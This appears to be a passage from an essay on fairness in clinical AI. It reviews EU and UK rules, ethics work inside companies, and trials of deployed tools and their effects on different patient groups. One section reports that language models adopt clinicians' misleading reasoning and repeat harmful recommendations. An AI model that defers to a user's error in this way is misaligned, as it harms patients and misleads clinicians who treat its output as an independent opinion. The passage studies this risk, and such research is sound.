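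These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage and public decisions about eligibility for health services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Until then, device law still applies to the software, but the Act's duty to look for bias in the data does not.

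The Act implies that a tool should work acceptably for all the people it is meant for, but doesn't specify whether that means equal sensitivity, calibration in each group or a minimum standard. Parchmann and colleagues similarly complain that the rules as a whole allow a wide range of technical measures, some much more effective than others. Some flexibility is sensible, because a cancer scan and a sepsis alarm need different tests. But two companies could both comply even if their tools performed very differently for the same minority.

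In Britain, the main duties come from medical device law, which covers safety and performance, and from the Equality Act 2010. The Act forbids service providers from disadvantaging a protected group without adequate justification, even through a rule that looks neutral. NHS bodies and other public authorities must also consider how to reduce the disadvantages that such groups face. This duty goes further than ignoring group membership and is closer to giving priority to the worse off, though a body can meet it by considering the matter properly and then deciding against a change.

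In September 2026 a national commission published its recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare, which are not binding unless the government acts on them. The NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) appeared at the same time, after a meeting of experts in July. The Observatory, an independent body, wants AI in the NHS to embed racial equity, and wants patients from diverse communities involved early. Involving patients fits the view that a rule is impartial if the people who live under it could accept it, and asking them is better than guessing what they would accept. But the Observatory's call creates no legal duty, and a developer could consult patients and then ignore them.

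### Documents and products

Critics say that much of this work produces principles, assessments and minutes while the product stays the same. Interviews with people who do ethics work at technology companies partly support this criticism. According to Stanford HAI, Sanna Ali found that company policies had little connection with what product teams did, and that products might be released without any advice from the ethics team. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 ethics professionals, who had little authority over products and made progress by presenting ethics as a response to regulation or as part of product quality. That approach can get an error fixed, but it is a poor way to challenge a profitable product that works as intended, such as an insurer's tool for refusing care.

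McLennan and colleagues accept that embedded ethics could become "ethics washing", a display of concern that protects a company from criticism. They reply that companies also have a financial interest in avoiding harmful products, and that regulation or certification may be needed where this interest is too weak. The financial interest is stronger for scandals than for slow harms, since a company loses little if a tool serves one group worse for years and few people notice.

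The defenders' best evidence comes from Stanford University. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a panel there that discusses a project's social risks with its researchers, who cannot receive their grant until they have completed the process. In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who responded said it had influenced their project's design. The figure is self-reported, and researchers who will apply for money again have a reason to answer favourably. It also measures changes to research plans, which are much easier to alter than a product on sale. Even so, more than two in five respondents said the panel had not influenced their design, so the others were probably not all answering just to please it.

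The kidney network's order to restore waiting time had a much more definite result because it specified what hospitals had to look for and by when, so they could not have met it by writing a statement about equity. Most of the duties described here are vaguer, with terms such as "reasonable efforts" and "representative data" that leave the hospital or manufacturer to decide when it has done enough. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a rule that covers thousands of different tools, but a hospital can add the detail itself by naming the groups it will check, the result that would count as failure, and the person who must then act.

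## What deployed tools have done for different patient groups

Patients may be no better off even after a hospital has identified its patient groups, set a standard for failure and put someone in charge. Researchers collect four kinds of evidence about tools in use: how the tool's predictions compare across groups, whether clinicians' decisions changed, whether patients received different care, and how many patients recovered, died or went blind. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the next.

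Suppose a warning system watches two groups, each with 100 patients who are about to deteriorate:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the system flags | 80 | 80 |
| Patients whose doctor decides to act | 60 | 40 |
| Patients who get treatment in time | 54 | 30 |
| Deaths prevented, at one per six treated | 9 | 5 |

Group X gets nearly twice as much benefit from the system as group Y, even though its sensitivity is 80% in both groups, because doctors act on fewer of group Y's alarms and treatment reaches fewer of those patients in time. An auditor who compared only sensitivity would pass the system. Conversely, a biased tool does little damage on a ward where everyone ignores it. The benefit also depends on the treatment itself, since equal care saves no one in either group if the treatment doesn't work.

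### Equal advice and unequal decisions

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a model's suggestion and could add it to their list. Before seeing the suggestion, dermatologists listed the right disease 38% of the time and primary care physicians 19%. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin.

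The model was about equally accurate on every skin tone. Its suggestions raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than 33%, but widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin. One possible reason is that doctors need some familiarity with a disease to recognise a correct suggestion. Before seeing any suggestion, primary care physicians who treated mostly White patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Withdrawing the model would probably be levelling down, since a gain this large is unlikely to have come from light skin alone. Training doctors better in how diseases look on dark skin seems more promising than further work on the model's fairness.

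In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patient's race and sex affect how doctors use a language model's advice. They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch either a White man or a Black woman describe chest pain from the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4.

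| | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 47% | 63% |
| Correct after advice | 65% | 80% |
| Average gain, in questions out of four | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The gains were almost identical. The physicians did better with the Black woman even before they received the advice, the opposite of what one would expect from bias against her, and the difference remained afterward. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

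The trial supports a narrower conclusion than the claim of maintaining equitable care in its abstract. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prepared answer, so GPT-4 could not advise differently about the two patients. The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only 25 physicians. If their gains typically varied by about 0.8 of a question, the data would be compatible with a true difference of about 11 percentage points in either direction. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review from July 2026, still cites this trial and calls AI's role in reducing physicians' bias uncertain.

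### Whether clinicians catch a biased model

Many hospitals rely on clinicians to notice when a model is wrong, and regulators have asked for explanations to help them do so. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

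Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For the age-biased model, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which is common in old people but irrelevant to pneumonia.

| | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

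Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased models, which could easily have been chance. Even a recovery of 7.2 points, the top of the plausible range, would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI. The biased models reduced accuracy far more than the ordinary models improved it, so a hospital that cannot tell which kind it has bought is taking a bad risk.

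These were image models from 2022, but later evidence on heatmaps is no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

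Doctors can argue with language models, which explain themselves in words. This creates a different problem, because the model may adopt the doctor's view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes tests of eight models on 61 published cases, in which the researchers added a clinician's reasoning, sometimes expert and sometimes misleading. The models' lists of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 65.8% of simulations before the models saw this reasoning, and in 93.5% afterwards. For recommended next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

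Letting the models do more computation before answering cut their repetition of harmful recommendations by 57.9% to 83.5%, depending on the severity of the harm. The researchers did not compare groups of patients. Still, a model may repeat the judgment of a doctor who has already decided that a patient is exaggerating her pain, and the doctor may mistake this for an independent opinion. Pairing clinicians with models is a weak safeguard against bias, because clinicians miss the models' bias and models repeat the clinicians'.

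### A chatbot that changed prescriptions

Advice can also change care through the patient. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in China. A random half of the patients who had booked with participating doctors could use a medical chatbot before the appointment. The chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

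The care patients received changed in the same directions. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used it, so the estimated effects on actual users were about six times larger, with a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

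Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability. This is plausible because developers face more risk when a chatbot recommends a drug than when it recommends a test. But the trial cannot confirm the motive, because it randomised access to the chatbot, not its caution. It did show that a chatbot with a consistent tendency can change what doctors do, so one whose value profile gives less weight to autonomy might too.

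It is unclear whether the patients were healthier. Those with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this could have been due to chance, or they may have gone elsewhere for care. Fewer antibiotics would be good for patients who didn't need them but bad for those who did.

The chatbot's users were more often young, male and employed. Care did not change for patients without access who saw the same doctors, so any benefit or harm from the chatbot went mainly to the groups that used it. Although the hospital had offered access by lottery, which is about as impartial as a procedure can be, the effects were still uneven.

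### A warning system in Toronto

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is one of the few tools that researchers have followed through all four stages. It predicts which patients on the general medicine wards will die in hospital or need intensive care. According to *From compute to care*, the system collects patients' data and updates their risk every hour. It sends high-risk alerts to the phones of the medical teams and the nurse in charge. Staff then follow a standard pathway for reassessing the patient and discussing the goals of care.

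The main equity study is *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*. The researchers compared admissions before the system started with admissions from late 2020 to mid-2022. They calculated which earlier patients the system would have flagged, and weighted the records so that patients in the two periods had similar characteristics. They then compared groups by age, sex, homelessness, and the wealth and ethnic make-up of patients' neighbourhoods.

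The system's predictions had broadly similar sensitivity in every patient group, but it raised more false alarms among the oldest patients. Similar sensitivity could not be assumed, because according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unequal outcomes*, nearly 75% of the work in an earlier review by Colacci and others reported bias.

*Decisions and care.* Staff recorded vital signs more often in all groups and gave more antibiotics. Code status orders record whether staff should attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart stops. The share of homeless patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while the share of other patients did not change significantly.

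Deaths among patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. In *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), Unity Health Toronto announced this as a 26% reduction. Within the separate groups, Colacci and colleagues found no significant change in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

The rise in code status orders may well be an improvement, since it suggests that doctors began asking homeless patients about their wishes. But we can't tell from the number of orders what they instructed or how the conversations went. Respect for autonomy requires an order to reflect the patient's own view, and the number would have risen just as much if tired residents had steered homeless patients towards refusing resuscitation. The pathway probably contributed more to the rise than the predictions did, because it included an instruction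 to have the conversation.

### What the Toronto study could have detected

The lack of significant differences in deaths is easy to misread as evidence that every group benefited equally. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a death rate from p₁ to p₂:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* gives 13,649 general medicine admissions for the main evaluation of CHARTwatch. Suppose, generously, that the equity study had as many and that they were split evenly between the two periods, with 2.1% of patients dying in the first:

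| Share of admissions | Patients in each period | Death rate needed in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 6,800 | about 1.5% |
| 10% | about 680 | about 0.4% |
| 5% | about 340 | below zero |

The sample was barely large enough to detect the overall fall in deaths. In a group with 10% of admissions, the system would have had to prevent about four-fifths of deaths for the study to detect an effect. A group with 5% would be expected to have about seven deaths in the first period, and even if the system prevented every death in the second, the study would miss the effect more than a quarter of the time. Correcting for multiple comparisons made detection harder still. The study could detect a 25-point rise in code status orders in a group this small, but not a half-point fall in deaths.

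The comparison over time is also limited because the pandemic changed hospitals in many ways between the two periods. The researchers lacked reliable data on race, language, and how staff responded to each alert.

Most warning systems have had less scrutiny than this. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Deterioration Index, sold by the records company Epic. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* notes that Epic did not report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. When Byrd et al. (2023) tested the index in eight Midwestern hospitals, bias measures were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which presents a newer system, reports that most scores in use had not been tested in important subgroups.

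### A randomised trial with results by group

Stronger evidence comes from CONCERN, a system that estimates a patient's risk from how nurses keep records. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check on them and write notes more often, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to either the system or usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

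*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* breaks the results down by sex, race, ethnicity and language. Clinicians opened the system's detailed screen about equally often for every group. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the system. The reduction was similar in most groups, but it was 58% among patients whose main language was not English.

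The difference between the language groups had a p-value of 0.0082, which remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that patients who cannot easily describe their symptoms in English gain most when a nurse's unspoken worry reaches the doctor. The researchers did the analysis after the trial, so the finding is promising but another trial needs to repeat it.

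The CONCERN trial is the best evidence here that an AI tool can improve health without leaving a disadvantaged group behind. But the trial compared care with the tool to care without it, so it cannot show whether any fairness measure, or any other decision about the model's values, contributed to the result.

### Tools that removed a step

The largest gains for underserved groups have come from tools that made care easier to reach. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations because the disease can damage the retina without noticeable symptoms and eventually cause blindness. Many never go because it means a separate appointment with another doctor. With an autonomous screening system, a clinic's own staff can photograph the eye and get a result from the software within minutes, without a specialist.

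Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to an AI examination during a diabetes appointment or to a referral to an eye specialist, with education about why the examination mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group had an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the 83 in the referral group. Because everyone in the AI group was examined, that group had no racial or income gap in completing the examination.

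Gaps can reappear at the next step. Of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result, nine did not see a specialist. The paper compares the 64% who did with the 22% in the referral group, but this comparison is biased in the software's favor, because people who have just heard that something may be wrong have a stronger reason to go. The trial did not measure whether anyone kept more of their sight.

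Results by race come from Johns Hopkins Medicine, which introduced autonomous screening at some of its primary care clinics in 2020. Huang, Channa and colleagues studied more than 17,000 adults with diabetes in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (2024). From 2019 to 2021, the share of Black patients who had their yearly eye test rose by 12.2 percentage points at clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. The clinics were not chosen at random, so some of the improvement may have other causes. A founder of the company that makes the software co-wrote both eye studies.

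A chatbot for mental health care in England worked in a similar way, guiding patients through online self-referral to the NHS's talking therapy services. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) analysed data on 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and by 6% at comparable services that did not. At the adopting services, referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among nonbinary people. The 179% rise started from a small number, so it represents far fewer people than the percentage suggests, and a referral is only the first step in treatment. This study was observational too, and researchers at the company that makes the chatbot led it.

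None of these studies compared a version designed for fairness with an ordinary one, so the gains are best explained by easier access. The eye system saved patients a trip, and many chatbot users commented that they valued not having to talk to a person. The groups that had found access hardest before gained the most. Putting the camera in an ordinary clinic instead of an eye hospital may have been an ethical choice, but it was a choice about where to use the tool, and it would also have helped if a technician had read the photographs as quickly as the AI did.

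Convenient tools do not always favour worse-off patients. The Chinese hospital's chatbot was free and easy to use, but it attracted younger, employed patients. The eye examination may have had a different result because clinic staff offered it to patients who were already in the room, whereas patients had to open the chatbot themselves.

### The missing trials of fairness methods

A direct test would randomise patients or hospitals to a tool with or without a fairness method, and then measure health in each group. No well-known trial has done this, though a small or recent one may exist. None of the studies in the evidence-gap review by Liu, Ning and colleagues qualifies, because they were all retrospective. Restoring kidney waiting time was a deliberate correction with measured effects, but it began everywhere at once, as did the changes to the lung and liver scores.

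The main obstacle is the small size of some groups. Suppose a minority's death rate is 1.0% with the old version of a warning system and 0.8% with the new one. By the formula above, a trial would need about 35,000 patients from that minority in each arm to detect the difference. If they make up 10% of admissions, the hospitals would have to enrol about 700,000 patients in total, more than 11 times as many as in the CONCERN trial. Randomising whole wards, as that trial did, would raise the number further.

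Some outcomes are also slow. Diabetic eye disease, for example, can take years to destroy someone's sight.

Health records often don't reliably show which group a patient belongs to. *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* compared hospital records with homeless services' records and found that the hospital had potentially missed homelessness in 39.2% of admissions and 63.6% of emergency visits. In Alberta, diagnostic codes identify only 19% to 36% of homeless people, according to *Association Between Homelessness and Mental Healthcare Utilization Among People With Addictions*. If the codes identify 300 of 1,000 homeless patients, a trial that relies on them will count the other 700 as housed, and the 300 may differ from the 700.

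A better design would concentrate on patients for whom the fairness method changes the tool's output. Two versions of a tool usually agree about most patients, who add only noise to the comparison. If the versions disagree about 5% of patients, the average effect across all patients is 20 times smaller than the effect among that 5%. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, a trial that enrols everyone needs roughly 400 times as many people as one that enrols only the 5%.

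For a care programme with 1,000 places, such a trial could work as follows:

1. The hospital scores every patient twice, once with a model that predicts cost and once with a model that predicts illness, and takes the top 1,000 from each list.
2. Suppose 700 patients are on both lists. They all get places.
3. Another 600 patients are on only one list, 300 on each. The hospital draws lots for the remaining 300 places, with 150 for each list.
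4. A year later, researchers compare those who won a place with those who did not, separately for each list. They measure health directly, with blood tests and interviews, because medical records would again favour people who see doctors often.
5. The list on which a place improved health more is the better guide to who should get one.

The lottery is easy to defend because there are too few places for everyone and nobody yet knows which list is right. Patients could state their own race, language and housing when they join, which would avoid much of the missing data. Several hospitals would need to pool their results to learn anything about small groups, and they should choose the groups and the main outcome before the trial starts. For warning systems, which have no fixed number of places, hospitals could introduce the revised version ward by ward in random order and measure something that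 happens sooner and more often than death, such as the time from the first sign of sepsis to the first antibiotic. This would be evidence about care, and would support a conclusion about health only if faster treatment is already known to save lives in similar patients.
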